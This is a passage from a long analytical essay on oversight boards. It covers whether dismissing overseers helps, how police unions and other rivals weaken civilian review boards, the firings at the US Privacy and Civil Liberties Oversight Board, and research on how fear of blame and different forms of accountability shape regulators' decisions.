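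New leaders cleared the backlog by the end of 2023. This suggests that at least some of the delay was avoidable, although they also had more colleagues to share the work. Donald Trump's budget proposals have sought to abolish the board, which would not address the causes of the explosions.

### Whether dismissing the person in charge helps

The third part of the test would be easier to apply if we knew how often a dismissal fixes the problem. Dismissals of overseers provide little evidence because disasters are rare and each one is different, but sports teams provide much more because they change managers often and play every few days.

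The debate began with a 1963 study of baseball by the sociologist Oscar Grusky, who found that, among 16 professional teams, those that changed managers more often tended to do worse. He thought that losing led to dismissals, which disrupted the team and led to more losing. William Gamson and Norman Scotch replied in 1964 that changing the manager might make no difference, because results depend mainly on the players. They called the dismissal "ritual scapegoating", which reassures everyone involved that something is being done. Van Ours (2026) explains in *Dust in the Wind* that firing the manager may also distract supporters from the owner's shortcomings.

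According to *Should the Manager be Fired?* (Elstein, 1977), firing a baseball manager often quiets the fans for a while and may improve the team's prospects for the rest of the season. But even if results improve, the new manager may not be the cause. Owners sack managers when results are unusually bad. Such results are partly bad luck, and luck tends to return to normal whoever is in charge (regression to the mean). To find the effect of the dismissal, we need to know what would have happened without it.

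Van Ours and van Tuijl (2016), in *In-season head-coach dismissals and the performance of professional football teams*, studied head-coach dismissals and team performance over 14 seasons of the top Dutch football league. They used bookmakers' odds to calculate each team's expected points from each match. A win is worth three points and a draw one, so expected points are three times the probability of a win plus the probability of a draw. The running total of the differences between actual and expected points measures how disappointing a team's season has been.

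They then matched clubs that had changed coach with similar cases in which the coach stayed. Teams did better after their coach left, but the comparison group improved as well, so the authors concluded that replacing the coach had not helped. Dielissen (2023) reuses their data in *The effects of a mid-season coach changes on team performance* and reports 59 coach changes in those seasons, 42 of them dismissals.

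Later studies applied much the same method to other seasons and to England. *Effectiveness of In-Season Manager Changes in English Premier League Football* (Besters, van Ours and van Tuijl, 2016) matched each change of manager with a season in which the same club had been about equally disappointing but had kept its manager. The table shows the increase in teams' points per match after the change, or after the equivalent moment in the matched season.

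| Study | Changes | Gain after a new manager | Gain with the same manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besters and colleagues, all changes | 61 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Besters and colleagues, dismissals only | 45 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| van Ours, Dutch league 2018–2025 | 31 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

In the most recent Dutch seasons, teams that kept their manager seem to have improved more, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Van Ours cites a review of 91 studies of dismissed business executives, which similarly found that replacing them had no statistically significant effect on average.

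Some evidence, however, suggests that dismissals can help. *Maybe The New-Manager Bounce Is Real After All*, Paine's newsletter article on baseball, reports "mild evidence" that a midseason change of manager helps by more than regression to the mean would predict. Dielissen found that dismissals helped when the team had been playing even worse than its league position suggested, which means the board was reacting to more than bad luck. He had only ten such cases, but the result makes sense, because a forum that examines conduct should be better at choosing whom to dismiss than one that looks only at results.

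Managers can still matter. Van Ours cites research on German football in which the best managers won considerably more points than the worst. But a club that sacks its manager in midseason has to choose from whoever is out of work, and the new manager inherits the same players. A government that replaces the members of a safety board without changing the board's powers or its access to information is in a similar position and may well get similar results, particularly because a safety board has less influence over a company than a football manager has over a team.

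Nor does the lack of improvement prove that clubs are looking for scapegoats, because they may be gambling. In van Ours's model, a manager's ability is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely for a newcomer. The club earns nothing if its manager's ability is below a minimum, *c*, and otherwise earns an amount equal to that ability. A newcomer is therefore worth this much on average:

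*(1 − c²) / 2*

If *c* is 0.6, a newcomer is worth 0.32. A current manager with an ability of 0.55 is better than the average newcomer (0.5) but is worth nothing to the club because he is below the minimum. Sacking him makes sense even though his replacement will probably be less able. By the same logic, a government could reasonably replace a board that was certain to miss the next danger with a new one that would probably miss it too.

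A dismissal might also make other overseers more careful, which comparing one club's results before and after would not detect. But it would have this effect only if they believed that being more careful would have saved the dismissed overseer's job.

### Disasters that nobody sees

Football researchers can count every match, including those a team was expected to lose but didn't, but a legislature judging an overseer seldom sees the disasters the overseer prevented. Suppose one regulator deals with 100 oil wells that will blow out unless it intervenes, and it prevents 95 of the blowouts. Another deals with four such wells and prevents none. Anyone who counts only blowouts will think the first regulator is worse, because it had five and the second had four.

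Scholars who study scapegoating usually find their cases by looking for disasters. The Minerals Management Service and the Financial Services Authority are well known because of what went wrong under their supervision. Nobody has a list of the bad wells and reckless banks that their staff dealt with, so it is hard to say what share of the dangers they missed. An overseer that did very little could also benefit from the lack of such a list, since it can claim to have prevented disasters that would never have happened.

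People can occasionally see the disaster a regulator prevented because it happened in another country. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The company seeking to sell it complained repeatedly about the delay. In late 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962. If no other country had approved thalidomide, she would have made the same decision on the same evidence, but the company's complaints might have been the only record of it.

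## How rival institutions discredit an oversight board

The company that complained about Frances Kelsey stood to make money if she gave in, so its complaints were weak evidence that she was doing her job badly. Most overseers have critics like this. An oversight board's rivals are the bodies that compete with it for authority or that it constrains. The rivals of a civilian board that reviews complaints about the police include the police department and the officers' union. The rivals of a safety committee at an AI developer may include the executives whose releases it can delay.

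Discrediting a board means lowering its standing so that its findings and orders carry less weight. Unlike scapegoating, this does not require a failure that a rival can blame on the board.

Honest criticism can also lower a board's standing, and critics' motives are hard to see. Observers can more easily check whether the criticism is true, given the powers the board had, and whether the critics would let the board fix the problem. For example, an officers' union might call a board ignorant of the facts but oppose giving it subpoena power, which would let it compel testimony and documents. The union may well prefer an ignorant board, but its opposition doesn't prove this, because someone can sincerely believe both that a board is ill-informed and that civilians should not have the power to question officers.

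### Reputation as a substitute for power

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied Kelsey's agency, the Food and Drug Administration, in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He treats an agency's reputation as what its audiences believe about its results, moral aims, expertise and respect for proper procedure. After thalidomide, many Americans saw the agency as their protector, and Carpenter argues that this reputation gave it influence over drug companies beyond its legal powers.

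The agency could have kept rejecting drugs even if everyone had despised it. A board that can only make recommendations has no such power. If a police chief ignores its advice, the main consequence for the chief is public disapproval, and the public won't disapprove much if it thinks the board is incompetent.

A board with a poor reputation may also lose its allies. *The Reputational Basis of Public Accountability* (Madalina Busuioc and Martin Lodge, 2016) argues that both sides of an accountability relationship look after their own reputations. The side that holds the other to account therefore works harder at it when doing so makes it look good. A city council gains little by defending a board that voters consider useless.

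New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board recommends discipline, but the police commissioner makes the final decision, so the board's influence can vary widely. *Getting It Right* (Ofer, 2016) reports that in 2012 the police department imposed no discipline in 40% of the cases the board referred to it. In the first half of 2015, under new leaders at the city and the board, officers received some discipline in 91% of the cases where the board recommended one of the two milder penalties. The two figures cover different sets of cases, and a more sympathetic city government may explain the change better than the board's reputation does. A board that depends on such goodwill can lose its influence just as quickly.

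### What American police boards can do

More than 160 American jurisdictions have some form of civilian police oversight, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Civilian Oversight*. In a survey of 97 oversight bodies, nearly eight in ten had begun in response to a local crisis over excessive force or racially biased policing.

Udi Ofer, then director of the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey, reviewed oversight of the 50 largest police departments with a group of law students. He counted only boards that investigate complaints themselves, not those that just review the police's own investigations.

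| Feature | Departments, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| A civilian board investigates complaints | 24 |
| The board has subpoena power | 19 |
| Most of the board's members are not the mayor's or police chief's choices | 9 |
| The board has some authority over discipline | 6 |

One of the six was Newark. Ofer had helped design its board, which had not yet started work. He concludes that many boards have failed because they were "rigged to fail", with too little authority and money for their task.

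A board that cannot discipline anyone has to persuade the police to do it. In a survey cited by the Council on Criminal Justice, 78% of oversight agencies said police executives listen carefully to their recommendations, but only 46% believed the executives frequently implement them. The agencies were describing their own influence, so both figures may be too high.

### Withholding information in Dallas

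In September 2018 an off-duty Dallas police officer killed Botham Jean in his own apartment, which she said she had mistaken for hers. Activists demanded stronger oversight, and the following April the city council replaced its powerless review board. The new board had 15 volunteer members, a budget, and the support of a city office that could investigate complaints.

The new board depended heavily on the police for information. *Exercises in Futility* (Hicks, 2023) reports that it could start an investigation only after a resident had complained to the police, received an answer and appealed. It had no subpoena power over officers, and none agreed to an interview in its first 18 investigations. Changa Higgins, an activist who had campaigned for the board, said the police even made the oversight office file public records requests for their data.

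In November 2022, Michelle Spencer told Dallas's police oversight board that officers had injured her during a wrongful arrest, and that she had lost her home and two jobs. The officers had not worn body cameras and declined to talk to the oversight office's investigator. Some witnesses said Spencer had been the aggressor. The board did not act on her complaint, and activists who had spent years lobbying for the board then turned on it. One demanded that its chairman, Jesuorobo Enobakhare, resign (NBC DFW, *Activists Attack Dallas Police Oversight Board They Helped Create*).

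The police chief, Eddie García, called Enobakhare an "outstanding advocate", and his spokesperson said he supported community oversight. The officers broke no rule by staying silent, and a lawyer might well have advised them to do so. But their silence could discredit the board without any attack from García. The board had to either drop complaints it could not check or uphold them without the officers' side of the story, and either choice would have damaged its reputation.

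Some of the board's troubles were not the fault of the police. It had waited two and a half years for the city's own police monitor to produce a review of officers' use of tear gas on protesters in 2020. Higgins also complained that Enobakhare had never set up a promised committee of outside experts, a step that did not require subpoena power.

### The police case against civilian boards

Police representatives often object that civilians are unqualified to judge officers. Tim Dimoff, a security consultant who has worked with review boards, says in News21's *Civilian oversight of police is popular, but does it work?* that officers doubt whether board members understand the quick decisions officers have to make on the street. Joe Clure, the head of the Arizona Police Association, says practitioners hold about three-quarters of the seats on certification boards in medicine, law and teaching,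 and he sees no reason to treat police differently.

Clure has a point that judging skilled work takes knowledge of it. But practitioners who run a board may be lenient toward their colleagues. And a resident who distrusts the local police cannot switch to another force the way a patient might switch doctors.

Another argument concerns who should run a police department. The Council on Criminal Justice, which is not a police organisation, recommends that chiefs keep the main responsibility for handling misconduct and the power to fire officers. It would be unfair to blame a chief for keeping a violent officer if only a board could fire him. A city that gives its board the final say on discipline should therefore expect the board to answer for the results.

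These are reasonable arguments against letting civilians make the final decision, but they don't justify withholding information from a board. Civilians who misunderstand police work will misunderstand it even more without the officers' accounts.

Boards can also learn about policing. Hicks cites research by the legal scholar Barry Friedman, who found that police departments often send board members to an academy where they use a simulator to practise deciding whether to shoot. But some members come to share the police's views after working with them, so a board that gets to know the police better may seem less independent. Activists in Dallas criticised Enobakhare for meeting García alone, while García wanted board members to do more to earn officers' trust.

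### Lawsuits, budgets and competing boards

In 2016 Newark passed an ordinance making its oversight board's findings of fact binding on the head of the police unless they contained a clear error. The police union sued, and a state court limited the board's powers. Nashville's police union went to court over a public vote on creating a board, claiming the petition for the vote had too few signatures. The vote went ahead, and 59% of voters supported the board, according to Krishnamurthy's *The Democratic Deficit in American Policing* (2023).

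A rival's lawsuit against a board can be legitimate. If state law forbids a city to give its board a certain power, someone should point this out, and the Newark union was at least partly right about the law. State legislators can also change the law to weaken every board in the state at once. Utah barred civilian bodies from having authority over police department decisions. In 2021, before a new oversight office in Phoenix had started work, Arizona passed a law requiring any board that independently investigates misconduct to include a large proportion of law enforcement officials.

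Rivals can do as much harm with less publicity by restricting a board's budget. Krishnamurthy cites estimates from the national association of oversight agencies that such agencies seldom receive more than 1% of what their city spends on the police. A board that can't afford enough investigators falls behind, and its critics can then complain about the delays.

Rival institutions can also influence who sits on the board. Police unions backed several candidates in Chicago's first elections for police oversight positions, as they were entitled to do. In Dallas, a council member appointed someone who had called for the board's abolition. Union pressure can also end a board altogether, as in 1966, when New York dismantled an earlier version of its review board after intense lobbying by the police union.

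The last method is to set up or propose a competing body. In 2022, Austin activists collecting signatures for a public vote on stronger oversight claimed that opponents were posing as them while circulating a petition for a weaker plan. A board's disappointed supporters can also set up a competitor. After several members of Buffalo's board resigned in frustration, the city council dissolved it, and a month later activists announced their own board, which residents would elect.

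### Criticism from both sides

Police unions call civilian boards unqualified, and activists say the boards are only for show. Black Lives Matter activists in Raleigh, North Carolina, for example, dismissed civilian oversight as "facades for accountability" because state law did not let boards subpoena witnesses or discipline officers. In Carpenter's terms, the unions mostly question a board's expertise, while the activists mostly question its results and moral aims.

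Unions and activists want opposite things from an oversight board, but each can make the other's complaint more convincing. If unions keep a board weak, it has few results to show activists. If activists then stop defending it, unions face less opposition when they ask for further limits. The Council on Criminal Justice describes the first part of this pattern, in which underfunded boards disappoint the activists who campaigned for them and lose their support.

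Activists sometimes help create the weakness they later complain about. Higgins told Hicks that he and his allies had left parts of the Dallas ordinance vague or weak to overcome union opposition and get enough votes. This may have been a sensible compromise, but it let the police and city officials interpret the vague parts.

A weak board may also receive fewer complaints, which leaves it even less informed. Krishnamurthy asked 1,537 Chicago residents about proposed boards that differed in their powers and in how members were chosen. People were between 5 and 10 percentage points more likely to say they would report misconduct or attend meetings if the board could discipline officers and its members were elected. The survey measured only intentions, but he also reviewed recordings of 78 oversight meetings in Dallas, Pittsburgh and Albany, and found that most had no comments from the public.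 This could have other causes, such as people not knowing about the meetings.

### Whether the boards change policing

Some evidence supports the activists' complaint about results. Krishnamurthy collected data on 242 American cities with more than 100,000 people, covering arrests from 1980 to 2020 and police killings from 2000. He matched each city that created a board with similar cities that had not, and compared how policing changed over the next five years. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the matched cities would have followed similar trends if none had created a board.

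He found no detectable reduction in police killings or in arrests for minor offences such as loitering and disorderly conduct. Police did not solve more homicides either. Minor arrests of Black residents fell by nearly 120 per 100,000 people in the first year but returned to their earlier level.

The boards may still have had an effect. The estimates for minor arrests suggest a fall of about 9%, or 160 arrests per city each year. A real fall of that size would be worthwhile, but it is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Police killings are rarer, averaging 1.39 per city each year, so a modest effect on them would be hard to detect.

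The study also provides little evidence about strong boards, since only about one in ten could discipline officers. Krishnamurthy suspects that the boards achieved so little because most lacked this power, but he had too few strong boards to test the idea. The Council on Criminal Justice cites two studies that linked boards with broader authority to better results, including smaller racial disparities in disorderly conduct arrests and police killings. It warns that neither study accounted for other changes over the same period.

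A board might also have power but not use it. A former supervisor at a Chicago oversight board told Krishnamurthy that the board could fire or suspend officers but had never used that power or even considered using it. If this is common, giving boards more authority will help less than reformers hope.

### When the critics are right

Voters gave San Diego County's Citizens' Law Enforcement Review Board the independence and subpoena power that the Dallas board lacked. It opened in 1992 with deaths and serious injuries as its priorities. Years later, it dismissed 22 death cases without investigating them, including the beating death of a frail 70-year-old inmate and the suicide of a 16-year-old girl in juvenile detention.

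Sue Quinn, who had worked for the board in its first five years, condemned the dismissals in an opinion article for the Voice of San Diego. The board had dropped the cases because they were more than a year old, but Quinn argued that this time limit did not apply to it. Even if the board was right about the limit, it had to explain why the cases had waited so long. It had always had a backlog, but it could have investigated the deaths first.

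Quinn's article deservedly damaged the board's reputation. She criticised something the board controlled. She wanted the board to investigate more, train its members better, and interview every witness in the most serious cases. She also thought that members who couldn't do the job well enough should resign.

Oakland, California, has one of the strongest police commissions in the country, created by voters in 2016. In February 2020 the commission and the mayor together dismissed the police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick. She sued, claiming that the commission had acted in revenge because she had reported misconduct by its members. Despite the lawsuit, Oakland's voters expanded the commission's powers in November 2020. As police chief, Kirkpatrick was plainly a rival of the commission, but in 2022 a federal jury agreed that her dismissal was retaliation and awarded her more than $300,000. A powerful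 board can do more harm if its members behave badly, so it also needs someone to answer to.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The most direct way to weaken a board is to dismiss its members. Congress created the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The board reviews the government's counterterrorism work, including surveillance, and advises the President and Congress, but it cannot stop a programme. But according to the EFF, a digital rights group, the board's first report on a surveillance law known as Section 215 played a critical part in persuading Congress to restrict surveillance.

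The EFF was much less impressed by a later investigation, which took six years and ended with a 26-page public summary of a classified report. The EFF complained that the board seemed "unable or unwilling to exercise actual oversight". It drew on a dissent by board member Travis LeBlanc, who wanted the board to examine the legality and effectiveness of the surveillance more closely.

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, LeBlanc and another Democrat, Edward Felten, received emails asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They refused, and the administration dismissed them along with the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin.

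Only one member remained, the Republican Beth Williams. *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that she told a conference the board was "open for business" but could not officially open new projects without at least two more members. The board's staff continued with existing work and also examined whether government efforts against disinformation had affected Americans' free speech, a priority of the new administration.

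In April 2026 the staff published a report on Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. It found that the FBI's searches for information about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and that 98.5% complied with the latest rules. Congress had to decide that month whether to renew the law, and The Volokh Conspiracy's blog post *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) used the report to argue for renewal.

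These findings may all be accurate, but two of the concerns the post described were that the FBI might be making too few legitimate searches and that agencies might not be fully using new powers to vet people entering the country. The three dismissed members might have raised different concerns. A board that has lost most of its members can therefore still lend its reputation to a programme, perhaps with less internal disagreement than before.

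### Removing members of independent bodies

LeBlanc and Felten challenged their dismissals in court, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ordered their reinstatement. The law that created the board doesn't expressly stop the President from removing its members, but Walton ruled that at-will removal conflicted with the board's design as a nonpartisan body of experts, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

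The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended the order six weeks later in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The judges thought the government was likely to win because Congress must clearly state any restriction on the President's power to remove officials. Courts have occasionally inferred a restriction for bodies that decide cases, but the privacy board only analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten objected that without them the board would have too few members to do its job. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had allowed other removals to stand despite similar arguments.

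In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by six votes to three in June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of some commissions from dismissal without good cause. The court held that the Federal Trade Commission exercises executive power when it issues rules, sues companies and judges cases against them, so the President may dismiss its members at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar commissions have probably lost their protection too. On the same day, the court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the institution's distinct history.

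The decision's effect on boards that only advise is less clear. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. He also accepted that some offices have no executive power, but his examples were federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The privacy board might qualify because it advises Congress, though it also advises the President and sits within the executive branch.

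Even if Congress may protect members of such a board from being fired, LeBlanc and Felten still have to show that it did. In November 2026 their lawyer told the appeals court that Congress had signalled this protection when it moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a crucial clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The court had not ruled by mid-November.

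Members of another federally created board have done better. According to the Democracy Defenders Fund's *Federal Judge Permanently Blocks Trump's Unlawful Federal Oversight and Management Board Firings* (2026), a judge in Puerto Rico permanently blocked the removal of three members of the board that oversees the territory's finances. The law that created the board expressly lets the President remove members only for cause, and it makes the board part of Puerto Rico's government.

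Congress could write a similar restriction into the privacy board's statute. The restriction might survive *Slaughter* because the board has so little power. If Congress also let the board halt surveillance programmes, agencies would find the board much harder to ignore, but the President would have a stronger constitutional claim to dismiss its members.

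## How the fear of blame changes what boards do

The fear of blame can change how a board acts long before anything goes wrong. When a government dismisses the members of one board, the members of other boards may become more careful about whom they offend. The fear may lead members to study the evidence more closely, but it may also lead them to choose whichever decision will attract the fewest complaints.

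### Keeping the complainers quiet

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a regulator who wants to make good decisions but also wants to look competent. The other two players are an electricity company that she supervises and an evaluator, who could be her future employer or her professional peers.

The company's costs are equally likely to be low or high, and only the company knows which. The regulator has some private evidence about the costs. She can be tough, by opening a review to cut the company's prices, or generous, by doing nothing. Toughness is correct if costs are low, and generosity if they are high. Able regulators have more accurate evidence than less able ones. Each regulator knows her own ability, but the company and the evaluator do not.

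The company announces in advance which mistakes it will publicise. If regulators care enough about their reputations, the company does best by complaining about wrong tough decisions and keeping quiet about wrong generous ones. The evaluator then learns whether each tough decision was correct, but not whether the generous ones were. In equilibrium, able regulators follow their evidence, while less able regulators are sometimes generous even when their evidence favours toughness.

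An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose half of regulators are able and read the costs correctly 90% of the time, while the rest do so 60% of the time. If they all follow their evidence, the evaluator will think a regulator is 60% likely to be able after a tough decision that proves correct, 20% likely after one that proves wrong, and 50% likely after a generous decision. When the evidence points to low costs, a less able regulator can expect the evaluator's estimate to average 44% if she is tough, compared with a certain 50% if she is generous. An able regulator can expect an average of 56% if she is tough, so she does better by being tough than by being generous.

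The less able regulator makes worse decisions when she plays safe. In this example, toughness would be correct 60% of the time and generosity only 40%. She starts to ignore her evidence if having the evaluator think she is certainly able, rather than certainly not, is worth more than about 3.3 times as much to her as a correct decision. But she will not ignore it every time, because if less able regulators were never tough, any tough decision would prove that a regulator was able, and the less able would all want to make one.

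A more familiar explanation for lenient regulators is capture, in which companies win them over with bribes or favours. Long terms may encourage capture because they give a regulator and a company time to build trust. In Leaver's model, however, short terms are the greater danger, because a regulator who will soon leave has more reason to worry about her reputation.

Leaver tested these predictions on 99 electricity companies in 39 US states between 1982 and 1990. Raising the commissioners' terms from five years to six was associated with a 12-percentage-point higher chance of a price review among companies whose costs had fallen most, and with no difference among those whose costs had risen most. The average increase was about six points. These results contradict the capture explanation. The version of the paper published in 2009 reports the same main result.

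An extra year was also associated with household electricity prices 0.067 cents lower per kilowatt-hour. Leaver estimates that this saved the average family about $20 a year, but the calculation assumes that a family used nearly 31,000 kilowatt-hours. A family using a more typical 10,000 would have saved about $7.

The records often did not show who had requested a review, and companies request reviews when they want to raise prices. Company requests probably do not explain the results, though, because prices were lower where terms were longer. Commissioners with longer terms might also have reviewed more because they were more experienced, but Leaver points out that reviews dropped abruptly after states shortened terms, before the commissioners could have lost any experience. Still, the length of a term is only an indirect measure of how much a commissioner fears criticism.

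Managers often relate to an oversight board as the electricity company does to its regulator. They know more than the board does, and they will complain if it delays a project needlessly, but they have little reason to tell anyone that the board was wrong to drop a concern. In Leaver's model, the bias disappears if the evaluator learns whether every decision was correct, because a less able regulator can then no longer hide its mistakes. Leaver therefore suggests independent audits that publicise good decisions as well as mistakes, and support for groups whose interests oppose the company's.

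### When refusing is safer than approving

Boards become biased towards tough decisions if critics expose wrongly generous ones but not wrongly tough ones. Drug approval is the standard example. If a regulator approves a harmful drug, patients fall ill and doctors may trace the cause, but patients who would have been saved by a drug it refused usually never find out. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration in the mid-1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise drug approvals but he could not find one investigation of a failure to approve a drug.

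A refusal does have one well-informed critic, the company that makes the drug, as Frances Kelsey discovered when she held up thalidomide. To see which error is more likely, let *q* be the probability that a drug is harmful, *H* the harm it would do in that case, and *G* the good it would do otherwise. Approval does more good than harm on average if:

*q < G / (G + H)*

Now suppose the official also cares about blame. Let *a* be the blame she expects if she approves a harmful drug and *b* the blame she expects if she refuses a good one. Each is the chance of being blamed multiplied by how much the blame would hurt her, in the same units as *G* and *H*. She will approve the drug if:

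*q < (G + b) / (G + H + a + b)*

Comparing the two formulas shows that she is too cautious if *a/H* is greater than *b/G*, and too lenient if it is smaller. Her error depends on how much blame she expects per unit of harm. If the two ratios are equal, she makes the right decision however much she fears blame. In the table's example, a harmful drug does 90 units of harm and a good one does 30 units of good.

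| Blame for approving a harmful drug | Blame for refusing a good drug | Highest risk of harm she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 60 | 0 | 17% |
| 0 | 60 | 50% |
| 60 | 20 | 25% |

A board that fears blame is likely to be too cautious when a product's harm is sudden and easy to trace, and the people who would benefit from it don't know that they would. It is likely to be too lenient when the harm is slow or has many possible causes, and the applicant is well organised.

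The balance can also shift within one agency. In the late 1980s, many people with AIDS knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for. In October 1988 activists surrounded the Food and Drug Administration's headquarters, and later that month the agency announced a faster procedure for drugs that treat life-threatening illnesses. The protest was not the only reason, since officials had already been working on the plan, but the agency could no longer assume that nobody would notice a delay.

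A committee that reviews AI models could wrongly approve a model or wrongly refuse one. Managers notice every delay, which makes approval the easier choice. After investigators trace an accident to a particular release, refusal may become easier for a while, even if the next model is safer.

### Records, ignorance, narrower duties and resignations

A board that fears blame can also protect itself without changing any of its decisions, most simply by building a paper record, as the law firm Debevoise advised after Boeing's directors won their case. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe the worry that people judged on their procedures will follow accepted routines and then use them to excuse poor results. Board members have limited time, so work that appears in the minutes may also displace unrecorded work, such as an unplanned conversation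 with an engineer. Records are still useful to a forum, since the lack of a written warning can be better evidence of negligence than the failure itself.

A board may also avoid learning things that would oblige it to act. Delaware's rule on ignored red flags gives directors some legal reason to do this, but people avoid inconvenient knowledge even without one. In a 2007 experiment, the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jin Xi Kuang let people choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When people knew that taking the $6 would leave a partner with $1 instead of $5, 74% chose the $5. In another version, they did not know how their choice would affect the partner but could find out for free by clicking a button, and 44% chose not to. The participants were students in a laboratory, and directors differ from them, but directors can also avoid information by not asking for it.

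Overseers can reduce their exposure by narrowing their duties. In 2002 a Scottish judge let a bank pursue a claim against auditors who allegedly knew the bank would rely on a company's accounts. He noted that the auditors had not disclaimed responsibility to the bank. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales soon recommended a disclaimer, and British audit reports now routinely state that the auditors accept responsibility only to the company and its shareholders.

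It can be useful for an overseer to state its limits honestly, but this becomes a problem if the overseer drops a duty it could perform and nobody else takes it on. The San Diego review board that dismissed 22 death cases as too old may have done this, though it is not clear that fear of blame was the reason.

Finally, directors can avoid blame by leaving the board. The economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz found that after outside directors unexpectedly left American companies, the companies performed worse and were more likely to correct their accounts or face a lawsuit for securities fraud. This fits the idea that directors leave to protect their reputations when they see trouble coming. But some may have tried and failed to prevent the trouble, and the departures themselves may have made matters worse.

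A resignation is more useful to outsiders if the director explains it, as most members of the AI ethics board at Axon, a police equipment maker, did in 2022. A director who leaves quietly "for personal reasons" may escape blame without warning anyone else.

### Judging the process or the outcome

If boards respond to blame in these ways, it matters what a forum blames them for. Psychologists have compared process accountability, in which people must justify how they decided, with outcome accountability, in which they are judged only by the result.

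In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked people to make probability judgments. Some expected to explain their methods to an interviewer, while others could earn a bonus for accuracy. The first group's judgments were better calibrated, meaning the probabilities they stated were closer to how often the events happened. This is possibly because worrying about results makes people stressed and rigid, while people who expect to explain their methods feel safe as long as they can defend them.

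Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that process accountability made people less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action. Continuing to invest is a danger for any board that has approved a risky project and would have to admit a mistake to stop it.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how they decided. If people know what the audience thinks, many simply move towards its view.

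*Do the Right Thing*, a study that simulated a meeting about an advertisement, describes how managers who must justify themselves may favour the style of reasoning their own department prefers, which makes it harder for a mixed group to agree. A police review board with some members chosen by the officers' union and others by activists could easily have the same problem.

Later experiments found more limits to the benefits of process accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people made predictions from several clues. Process accountability consistently produced better judgments than outcome accountability when each clue could be weighed separately, but this advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on the others. An oversight board's hardest problems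 are often like this. An odd message between AI agents may mean little by itself but a great deal if the monitors are also switched off. The title of another experimental paper gives its main finding: *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results apply to real organisations. Participants in these experiments usually did not know which methods the interviewer would approve of, so they had to think of reasons that would convince almost anyone. Employees generally know which procedures their organisation approves of, and may follow them even when they are bad. Experimenters may also have shown more respect to participants in the process groups, who often got an interview, than to those in the outcome groups, who sometimes got only a bonus.

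*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* provides the best evidence about overseers themselves. Participants read 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt organisation, half of which suggested that its chief executive had mismanaged it. They could not take notes, and then estimated how likely mismanagement was and justified the estimate from memory.

In one version of the experiment, 85 judges and other legal professionals took part, and some of them expected to explain their judgments face to face to their peers and professors. This group remembered more of the evidence and made fewer factual errors. Based on the published statistics, accountability explained roughly 8% of the variation in recall and 6% of the variation in errors. Accountability did not make participants better at weighing conflicting evidence in their written reasons. The experiment shows that the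 accountable group prepared more carefully, but it can't show whether they reached better conclusions, because the case had no correct verdict.

Accountability had no effect in two earlier versions of the study, with 86 students and 77 professional regulators. The researchers had mentioned it only in the written instructions, and many participants apparently missed it. A board might similarly pay little attention to a yearly reporting duty that nobody follows up.

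### An ombudsman with no power to punish

Outside the laboratory, even mild criticism can change how an organisation behaves. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about English councils, can recommend an apology or compensation but cannot force a council to do anything. In serious cases it issues a public interest report. Senior figures at the council must discuss the report, and the council must announce it to the local press.

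Elston and Wang (2025), in *Low-stakes accountability and public service turnarounds*, examined reports from 2013 to 2019 about adult social care, such as help for elderly and disabled people. They matched 48 councils that had received a report with 85 that had not but had similar complaint records. After a report, the number of complaints the ombudsman upheld fell by 57%, or about three a year, relative to the matched councils. This estimate is imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval from 4% to 81%.

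Councils seem to have made real changes. Two years after a report, their leaders were making about nine more major decisions about social care a year, and the councils employed about 30 more frontline staff. But upheld complaints had already fallen by almost half in the year of the report. Elston and Wang suggest that staff improved their work immediately because they expected their leaders to start paying attention.

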